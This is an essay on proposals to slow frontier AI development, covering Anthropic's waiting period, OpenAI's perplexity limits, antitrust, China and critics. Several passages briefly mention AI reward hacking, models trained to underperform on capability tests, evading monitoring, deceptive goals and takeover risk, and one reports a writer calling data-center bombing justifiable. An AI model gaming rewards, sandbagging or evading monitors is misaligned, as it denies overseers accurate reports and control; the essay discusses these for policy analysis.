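Anthropic's own commitments are real but small compared with the requests. Its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants in law. This suggests how long Anthropic thinks it can wait while its competitors remain free to continue.

### What the speed limit would measure

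The speed limit applies to the number of days between the end of a model's training and its first use in making better models. This is much simpler to measure than how close a company is to recursive self-improvement, which no instrument shows. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment in full. Anthropic will not use a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models until 14 days after training it.

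Such a wait limits how many generations of AI can build on one another in a year. Even if a model could train its successor instantly, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four.

The speed limit restrains ordinary progress much less than it restrains a sudden acceleration. If a company needs 90 days to build each generation of models with the help of the previous one, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and reduce the pace by about 13 percent. A 90-day wait would halve the pace. These reductions are upper limits, because the company's older models can continue the research during the wait.

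It does not limit how much each generation improves on the last. Someone also has to decide which models advance the frontier, which research aims at capabilities, and when training has ended. The end of training is not obvious when developers save many versions of a model and keep adjusting it. An engineer who uses a new model to make training cheaper is arguably working on efficiency, but cheaper training also makes the next model stronger. Embedded evaluators could watch for such evasions, which outsiders would be unlikely to see.

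Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's first essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he should stop. After reading the sequel, he thought 85 was a fairer figure than 50. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the critical level of capability.

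On that assumption, six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, which falls within the year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström's criticism therefore applies much more strongly to what Anthropic has promised than to what Amodei wants Congress to require. It also applies to the proposed law if a year would not be enough, as advocates of a halt believe.

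### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI wants to limit how capable models become rather than control the time between generations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's sequel. They argue that people must continue building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans.

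*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for limits that could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a threshold, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI also wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and cites the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September.

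This is in effect a series of conditional pauses. Unlike in the 2023 version, the developer must stop at an agreed level of general capability, even if no test has found a particular dangerous skill. This reduces the need to guess which skills to test for, but it requires a reliable measure of general capability.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested such a measure eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from one process, training a model to predict a huge amount of text, and that other techniques mostly harness the result. If so, the quality of a model's predictions should show how far the field has advanced.

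A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Perplexity* measures how well it does this on text it has not seen before. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

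Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/32. Their product is 1/4096, or (1/8)⁴, so their geometric mean is 1/8. The average negative log-probability is ln 8, or about 2.08, and its exponential, the perplexity, is 8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

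OpenAI published its models' scores for the first time. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. The scores are logarithms of perplexity, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains; perplexity itself can't be below 1. OpenAI measured them on its internal source code. If it used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2, and the average probability the models gave to the correct token rose from about 37 to 45 percent.

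Pachocki associates the earlier end of that range with fluent conversation and the later end with expert hacking and results on open mathematical problems, though the improvement in score may look small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator could therefore measure the next improvement in score precisely and still not know what a model would be able to do after it.

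Limiting perplexity has one important advantage over the limits on computing power that many halt proposals use. The limit would not weaken as pretraining became more efficient, because it applies to the result, however few chips are needed to reach it. For this reason, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers perplexity a much better basis for a limit than computing power alone, though he is unsure it is exactly the right one.

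Next-token prediction is an awkward measure of how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models were better at it than people. By that standard, AI passed humans years ago, when it could do very few human jobs. OpenAI would need other tests to say how capable a model was "relative to people".

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores over time, praised Pachocki for sharing OpenAI's, and offered to work on common measures. He calls the measure *pretraining loss*, the logarithm of perplexity, and thinks it is an excellent research tool, but he sees three problems with using it as a limit.

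The first is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training. Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. They then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

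OpenAI's graph supports this objection. Mowshowitz notes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If governments had capped perplexity at GPT-4's level in 2023, most of OpenAI's progress over those years could still have happened. But pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a cap would restrain OpenAI more now than in 2023.

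In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated this gap using models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52 percent as fast as they did at the frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Such a cap would not stop progress, but it would be a considerable success for people who want to slow it.

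Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training to raise the loss without making the model worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model trained never to use the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, even though it might be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones could be hard to tell from legitimate changes in how a company trains models or divides text into tokens.

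Honest companies would also have trouble comparing perplexity scores, which depend on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens. OpenAI's competitors, for instance, can't test their models on its internal code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared test. But *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) showed mathematically that perplexity may be an unsuitable basis for choosing between models.

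The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. In reinforcement learning, a model learns to do whatever earns a reward, and a badly designed exercise can reward cheating. Anthropic uses thousands of such exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a perplexity limit could make models improve more slowly but behave worse. A regulator could limit both stages of training, though reinforcement learning has no measure as simple as perplexity.

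Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. He would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could work alongside Amodei's waiting period. They are closer than loss to what people fear, but harder to assess. For example, a company could train a model to do badly on a capability test, just as it could worsen the model's perplexity.

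The two companies disagree less than this list suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues report that he acknowledged several of the difficulties himself, including advances outside pretraining. They conclude that even a simple perplexity limit would be worth adopting if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They worry most about an overhang, the same build-up of unused methods that could cause a sudden jump after a halt. They would therefore also restrict progress in pretraining algorithms, which brings their version of pacing closer to the research bans in proposals for a halt.

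### Limits without a number or an enforcer

As of early December, OpenAI's proposal doesn't restrict anyone. It doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if they didn't. OpenAI could now train a model with a much lower perplexity without contradicting anything it has proposed.

Agreeing on a measure before choosing the limit still has some value. Once a company knows that a particular limit would stop its next model but not a competitor's, it has a reason to fight that limit, so it may accept a principle more easily beforehand. The published scores also let outsiders see how fast OpenAI's pretraining is improving. But a company gives up very little by endorsing a principle, so Altman's support for one does not show that he would accept a limit that forced OpenAI to stop.

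Anthropic's 14-day wait is more definite, and the embedded evaluators may be able to tell if Anthropic breaks it, but the penalty would mostly be embarrassment. Anthropic is now a listed company, so shareholders might sue if it lied about its practices, but nothing appears to prevent it from openly ending what it calls an experiment. It has already retreated from one safety pledge, and the competitive pressure it blamed remains. The kind of law Amodei wants would be much harder to abandon, particularly if it gave evaluators' findings legal consequences.

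A law that set a numerical limit and named an enforcer would still need to specify who decides when the limit may rise. Pachocki would keep it in place until developers understood their models' behavior and had better ways to monitor them, such as a successor to today's tools for reading a model's written reasoning. Perplexity can be used to check whether a model has reached the limit, but not whether people understand the model well enough to go beyond it. Companies that made this judgment themselves could raise the limit whenever it became inconvenient, while an independent body that was never satisfied would turn the limit into a halt on further improvement in pretraining.

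## The case against a coordinated slowdown

Pacing works best if the leading companies slow down together, but its opponents object to that coordination. Few deny that AI needs safeguards, and their reasons for opposing coordination differ. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, trust each company to be careful without a common rule. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, doesn't trust the largest companies to write rules for everyone else. Others fear that China would take the lead, or that people would die waiting for medicines that AI could have helped find.

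### Customers and courts

Zuckerberg responded to Amodei's September essay three days after it appeared, writing in a post, "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Companies therefore have a commercial reason to build AI that does what its users ask. He added that they face "significant liability" if their models cause harm (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

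He cited Meta's decision to delay Muse, an AI agent it launched in September, because of safety and security concerns, without asking competitors to wait too. At a conference that day, Huang similarly said that a company should pause if it notices that a product is unsafe, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train on, so it has a lot to lose from a slowdown.

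This is a good argument about defects that customers notice. An agent that deletes its owner's files will lose users quickly, and its developer will want to fix it before launch. But the argument assumes that the people harmed can take their business elsewhere or sue, and that the company can afford to compensate them.

Customers have little influence over a model they never use. The Hugging Face attack, for example, happened during an internal test. Meta's delay of Muse is therefore weaker evidence, because Meta was about to sell that product. Some customers also want a model that harms other people. A criminal would prefer an agent that hacks hospitals on request to one that refuses.

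Liability could deal with some of this, because Hugging Face can sue OpenAI even though it wasn't a customer in the ordinary sense. But no company can pay out more than it owns. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, an accident that killed a million people would do $13 trillion of damage, far more than any AI developer could pay. The developer's shareholders would lose everything, but they would lose no more if the accident killed a billion people, and nobody could sue if it killed everyone.

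To fix this, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, and that companies be required to carry insurance. Liability would then have some effect on companies before a disaster. But lawmakers or judges would have to change the rules, and Huang says "we don't need any new laws", as Huamani reports.

### Sacks's objection

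David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argues that companies worried about making a dangerous superintelligence can choose not to make it, without anyone's help. The Chinese financial news service Cailian Press reported in September that he pointed out that no regulation prevents them from slowing down. He thought that for companies to offer not to build a superintelligence in exchange for the regulations they favor looked like extortion.

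The usual reply is that if one company stops, its rivals will continue. If four companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 18.5 percent. If one company stops, the chance falls to about 14.3 percent, so more than three-quarters of the danger remains. The company that stopped has also given up its influence over the others.

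Stopping alone is also expensive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, explained in June that a company recovers much of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). Ball was complaining about government limits on releases, but a company that delays voluntarily loses the same weeks of income.

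A company should still do what it reasonably can alone. Sacks is right that a company gives up nothing by publicly supporting a slowdown, and Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks shows that a company can act before it has an agreement. His objection fails only if he means that separate decisions would be enough. They might be if the danger came mainly from a company's own models, but Amodei worries that it could come from any developer's models.

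### The cartel argument

In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, an essay published the day after Amodei's, Gomez objects to a few dominant companies deciding both the safety standards and the speed of progress. He calls their plan "a cartel by any other name". A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to produce less, or charge more, than they would if they were competing. Gomez does accept that AI needs guardrails and that attacks on computer systems are getting cheaper faster than defenses are improving.

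Ball's account of the industry's finances suggests why a coordinated slowdown might be profitable for the leading companies. A company that delays alone has less time to earn back its training costs. If all the leaders delay together, each model stays near the frontier for longer, and they can spend less on replacing it. So a company could profit from a slowdown even if its fear of AI is sincere.

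Gomez supports his case with two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave official status to three credit-rating firms without publishing criteria that would let others qualify. The firms collected fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. The commission later recognized a few others, but mergers absorbed them, and by 2000 only the original three remained. Those three went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In Europe, car manufacturers won an exemption from competition law in 1985 after arguing that they should control who sold and serviced cars because cars were complex and safety-critical.

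Credit rating firms failed by being too generous to their clients, and embedded evaluators could become lenient in the same way if they depended on AI companies for money or access. This risk is a much stronger reason to have a public body choose and pay the evaluators than to let the companies train models as fast as they like.

Two ideas from supporters of the slowdown show what Gomez fears. Huamani reports that Elon Musk suggested competitors get a week or two to review one another's new models, which would let established companies inspect a newcomer's product before customers could buy it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry and modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. His proposal would be safer, because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the stockbrokers' body and can overrule it, but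 much would depend on whether the AI body had a comparable supervisor.

A slowdown could hurt smaller companies even if nobody intended to exclude them. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026), a report for NPR, describes critics' concern that a slowdown would consolidate the power of the frontier companies just as many others are trying to catch up. Suppose evaluators and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 percent of its revenue on them, while one with $200 million would spend 10 percent.

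Whether a slowdown reduces competition depends on whom the rules cover. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company like Cohere would be exempt and would find it easier to catch up. A limit on all large training runs, or a license that every developer had to buy, would be much worse for competition. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, predicts that the industry will become less competitive even without a slowdown, because established companies can best afford ever-larger models.

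One can also accept most of Gomez's complaint and still want AI to slow down. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but said it "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". A law written by elected representatives would meet that objection better than an agreement among the companies.

### Why joint limits are legally risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead warned that a court may treat a joint delay as a restriction on output, and that good intentions may not help.

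The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Engineers could still set standards for safe construction. By analogy, AI companies probably face less legal risk if they share test methods than if they agree on how fast their products will improve.

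On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, in a federal court in California. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they rely on the executives' public statements and on press reports, with no leaked documents. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said two days later that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

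The plaintiffs argue that slower progress harms customers, including, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), people who pay for subscriptions. They don't allege that the safety fears are fake. They want triple damages and an order to stop. They may struggle to prove that the companies really agreed on speed, since a company can endorse an essay without promising to delay a product. Even so, company lawyers now have an obvious reason to advise against the kind of commitment that would make pacing work.

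By October the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the administration called "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had already given his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, but also offers a way to structure safety talks without an exemption.

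Antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a formal exemption but thought government guidance could help. For example, the Justice Department can issue a business review letter telling companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One expert pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller similarly thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver implies.

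That may be enough for joint research or shared tests, but probably not for a common limit on the pace of development. A business review letter doesn't prevent private citizens from suing, so the September lawsuit could have gone ahead even if the companies had obtained one. Congress would have to pass an antitrust exemption to protect an agreement on pace. A narrow exemption could permit a stated minimum wait between generations of models, exclude agreements on prices or customers, put a public agency in charge, and expire unless Congress renewed it. Congress could also avoid the problem by imposing the wait directly.

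### Would China take the lead?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the open-weight models (which anyone may download and modify) that the rest of the world builds on. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of both. Inspectors and pre-release tests suit a model that its owner can withdraw, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. China already leads in open-weight models. By Leavy's account, people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months.

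Download counts overstate the number of users, because one developer's software may fetch the same model thousands of times. The figure is still large enough to suggest that many foreign companies are building on Chinese AI. But it is better evidence about the race for customers than about the race to superintelligence, which Amodei wants to slow.

The China argument assumes that American companies would slow down and Chinese ones would not. How much this would matter depends on the size of the slowdown. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped completely. If American progress slowed by 13 percent, which is the most that a 14-day wait would slow a 90-day development cycle, a six-month lead would last nearly four years. If progress halved, the lead would last one year. The United States could therefore slow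 down modestly and stay ahead for some time, but the longer waits that Amodei wants written into law would be hard to sustain without Chinese participation.

The argument also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it. If nobody can control it, the United States building it first would be no safer than China doing so.

Chinese officials reacted with hostility to the September calls. Amodei's essay said that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and Beijing dismissed the campaign as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that such confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI. He was defending international governance, at least in principle, so his statement doesn't establish that China would refuse a mutual limit,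 but it suggests that Chinese leaders won't accept one presented as a way to keep them behind.

The Chinese business press was also suspicious. The Cailian Press headline suggested that the four American companies probably wanted a monopoly and more sales. The article relied on American and Canadian critics, including Sacks and Gomez, and quoted no Chinese researchers. Some leading Chinese scientists have supported limits. In March 2024, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang joined Western colleagues in Beijing in calling for "red lines", including one against AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval.

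Official contacts have achieved little. American and Chinese diplomats held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries appear to have reached no comparable agreement on training frontier models by early December 2026, when Amodei was still urging the US government to seek Chinese cooperation. Trump had ruled out a slowdown because he wanted to stay ahead.

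John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that limits adopted by one company or country will struggle to hold until the United States, China and the main developers negotiate together. This is a serious objection to slowing down alone, but it is also a reason to start negotiating, since each government currently cites the other's progress to justify rushing.

### What a year of delay would cost

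A slowdown would do harm even if it didn't change who leads in AI. If more capable AI would add one percentage point to the world's annual economic growth, a one-year delay would leave the world economy about 1 percent smaller in each later year than it would otherwise have been, a loss of more than a trillion dollars annually. Patients might also wait longer for new treatments, and some would die before the treatments arrived.

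Amodei has a partial answer to the objection that a slowdown would delay AI's benefits. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he said at the September conference that companies were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value AI could provide even if it stopped improving. Schools, hospitals and businesses could keep benefiting during a slowdown by making better use of existing models. But the figure is a guess by someone who sells those models, and the argument is more convincing for office work than for diseases that today's models can't help cure.

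Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, has made one of the most explicit estimates of what people would lose by going without it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he mostly considers the interests of people who are already alive. One simple version of his calculation assumes that:

1. people have about 40 years left to live on average;
2. a superintelligence that went well would stop aging, leaving everyone with a healthy young adult's risk of death and a life expectancy of about 1,400 years;
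3. a superintelligence that went badly would kill everyone immediately.

If *p* is the chance that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe, building it gives people an average of (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years of life. This equals the 40 years they would have without it when *p* is about 97 percent. By this measure, people alive today should prefer building superintelligence to never having it unless catastrophe is almost certain.

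The result depends mostly on the second assumption. If superintelligence only doubled the remaining 40 years of life, the break-even chance of catastrophe would fall from 97 to 50 percent. The calculation also compares building superintelligence with never building it, which nobody who favors pacing proposes. In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety improves with time, and in many of them the best course is to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pause briefly before using it fully. That is fairly close to Amodei's view that a slowdown makes more sense now than it did in 2023. But Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

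Counting future generations greatly lengthens the delay that could be justified. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that if their lives count equally, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

The harm of a one-year delay to people alive today is easier to estimate. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8.2 billion. On the extreme assumption that AI would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of them, a reduction of less than a tenth of a point would be enough. Amodei expects an extra year or two of alignment work to reduce the risk greatly, so on his view the delay is easily worth it. On the extreme assumption, someone who puts the entire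 risk at half a percent would be right to refuse the delay, because even eliminating that risk would save fewer lives than the delay would lose.

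## Where safety advocates and critics of technology disagree

Estimates of the harm from a delay count late cures and slower growth as losses. Many safety advocates accept this and want those benefits eventually, but some critics of technology do not want them at all. *AI and Its Discontents*, a mid-2026 Dispatches essay built around interviews with activists, discusses Amodei's 2024 forecast that AI could soon defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty. The essay calls the forecast implausible and also objects to the future it describes. It argues that once machines did everything better, people would have nothing left to discover or create, and that freedom from disease would not make up for that.

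The author also interviewed Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind the draft agreement for a worldwide halt. Bourgon is excited about cleaner energy and new materials, if people can get them safely. Even with safe superintelligence, he would worry about who held power and how people would find meaning without jobs. But he calls this "a much more fun problem" and suspects people could work it out, perhaps with the AI's help.

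Bourgon and the essay both call for frontier development to stop now, but they would disagree if someone proved that AI could be controlled. That proof would remove Bourgon's main reason for a halt, but only one of the essay's many reasons, and perhaps not the most important.

Some people worry both about AI that escapes human control and about AI that obeys its operators. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, which checks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, told Dispatches that a rogue AI is possible but not the likeliest outcome. He is more worried about war between states and about workers losing their bargaining power, and an obedient AI could cause both. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, estimates a 50 to 70 percent chance that AI kills everyone if there is no treaty, but he also fears that a controllable superintelligence would hand power to a few people.

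### The 2023 debate among safety advocates

Safety advocates have disagreed among themselves since at least 2023, when a group of them publicly debated a pause. All of them thought AI was dangerous, but *Pause For Thought* recounts that the organizers couldn't find anyone to defend the six-month pause that many of the advocates had signed a letter to support. Most thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big models anyway, so the pause would change little.

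Some preferred a "surgical" pause, which would begin just before AI became dangerous and last as long as the leader could stop without being overtaken. If China were two years behind, the West would pause for slightly less than two years. This would give researchers the most time to study the most advanced models. But nobody knows exactly when AI will become dangerous or how large the lead is, so a surgical pause could easily start too late.

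Others wanted stronger measures. David Manheim proposed a regulator that would approve small systems quickly and examine frontier models closely. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, which might last a few decades before better algorithms and cheaper chips made it unenforceable.

In her essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose opposed any pause. She expected the least careful researchers to move to countries that had not paused, and companies that obeyed to look for loopholes. She also thought alignment was going fairly well, since developers had taught language models to behave. Her opponents answered that a model might say nice things to the people who control it while secretly having other goals. One reply under the essay accused her of assuming, without argument, that an international agreement was impossible.

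Afterwards Manheim concluded that the vast majority of the disagreements were about predictions, not values. Optimists about alignment opposed a pause and pessimists supported one, and Manheim thought most of the pessimists would accept evidence that a particular system was safe. If so, research can gradually settle the argument. Bourgon and the Dispatches essay disagree about what would make a good life, which no experiment could settle.

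### Karnofsky's worry about partial pauses

Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, explained why someone who wanted a pause might still hesitate to campaign for one. In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), he wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately. It would stop general improvements in AI, the research on algorithms that could contribute significantly to them, and the building of more chips for large training runs. Development would then proceed in small steps with pauses between them, possibly for decades. (He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He has since joined Anthropic.)

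But he feared that campaigners would get only a "partial pause", and described four ways this could happen:

1. Some countries pause, and researchers move to others.
2. Governments ban large training runs but leave chips and algorithms alone, so AI advances extraordinarily fast once the ban ends.
3. Loopholes turn the rules into an honor system. Cautious people leave AI development, and less cautious people race ahead.
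4. Governments restrict the wrong thing, for instance by limiting the deployment of language models but not their training.

The fourth case matters most here because many critics of technology want limits on deployment. Karnofsky expected such rules to have the same effect as an honor system. Careful developers would drop out, so AI capabilities would advance even faster relative to safeguards, and the rules could be worse than none. But he was not sure, and wrote only that it was much harder to say whether partial pauses would be good.

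His worry hardly applies to a school banning chatbots, since no safety researcher would leave a laboratory because of it. It is more serious for a broad ban on releasing new models. Companies could keep training more capable models in private, with the public learning less about them, and politicians might think they had dealt with the danger. But companies pay for training partly by selling models, so a long ban would also leave them less money to train new ones.

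Karnofsky thought a US law against training models larger than the current best would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement and no limits on chips, because it would show other countries that America took the danger seriously. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to overturn it and enforcement was spotty.

Karnofsky put more hope in conditional pauses, which people who thought the risks small or distant could also accept. Some advocates of a halt distrusted this compromise, complaining that colleagues praised the companies' conditional policies in public while privately wanting all development to stop. In October 2023 Amodei, explaining Anthropic's policy on a podcast, called a pause an extreme position that didn't make much sense to him. Karnofsky had acknowledged that governments might treat company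 policies as sufficient, and wrote that regulation should almost certainly be stricter. Anthropic's later retreat from its pledge to halt suggests that the sceptics were right to doubt how long a voluntary condition would last.

### Safety advocates on the autumn 2026 plans

Safety advocates repeated much of this argument when Amodei proposed pacing. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wrote that the AI Futures Project considers Amodei's plan a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. The project is a forecasting group that had been working on pacing for several months.

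Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence. Amodei expects an extra year or two of work to reduce the risk greatly. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, even if AI speeds up the research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an international agreement, which Amodei's essay mentions sparingly.

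Lifland would therefore reverse the order of Amodei's plan. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. This fallback is a form of pacing, so both plans could lead to pacing. But pausing first uses up the American lead during negotiations. Scher and colleagues put that lead at about six months.

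Other safety advocates would rather not choose between these measures. The philosopher Will MacAskill, quoted in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at perhaps 1 to 40 percent and favors an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, in which many policies each help a little. He presents this as an alternative to the shutdown that Yudkowsky and Soares demand. Someone who thinks anything short of a halt ends in extinction has much less reason to value such policies.

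PauseAI, MIRI and the British campaign group ControlAI all want something stronger than pacing. ControlAI helped write *A Narrow Path* (2024), which proposes preventing superintelligence for at least 20 years. A search found no statement by any of the three organizations on Amodei's essays or OpenAI's proposed limits. It would be wrong to assume they oppose both, because a group that wants a halt can still support a law that slows companies down in the meantime.

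### Kingsnorth's two kinds of refusal

Critics of technology also differ widely in what they want. Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and Orthodox Christian who lives in Ireland, sees AI as the latest form of something much older. Repp points out in *Against the Machine by Paul Kingsnorth* that Kingsnorth's 2025 book spends as much time on cars, smartphones and lawnmowers as on AI. The book's target, the "Machine", is roughly modernity. The New Atlantis' *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'* criticizes the idea as too vague to call correct or incorrect, but takes the warning seriously.

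Kingsnorth describes the Machine as a human tendency that builds up into a mass of "power, control and ambition". He might therefore think that proof that people could control AI would make things worse, because they would have even more of the control he objects to.

Kingsnorth describes two ways to refuse technology, "raw" and "cooked". Crisis Magazine's *Against the Machine?* explains that he borrowed the terms from the anthropologist James C. Scott's history of peoples who fled into the hills of Asia to escape the state. A cooked refuser stays in modern society but draws lines. Kingsnorth, for example, won't scan QR codes, though he publishes online. A raw refuser gives up screens altogether and lives apart with others who have too. Kingsnorth associates the raw mindset with bombing data centers.

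Kingsnorth, a former road protester, told Sayers (2025) in *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?* that destroying a technology that would destroy life could be justified if nobody got hurt, and that bombing data centers would be a good idea if they were used to develop superhuman AI. But he thought the bombing would fail, because people would always rebuild the data centers unless they learned to see the world differently, and because a global digital system has no central computer that anyone could hit with a pickaxe.

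This is truer of the internet than of frontier AI, which depends on a few enormous data centers and on chips from very few manufacturers. Scher and colleagues therefore think governments could enforce a halt. Kingsnorth may still be right that a halt would not last in a society that keeps wanting what AI offers.

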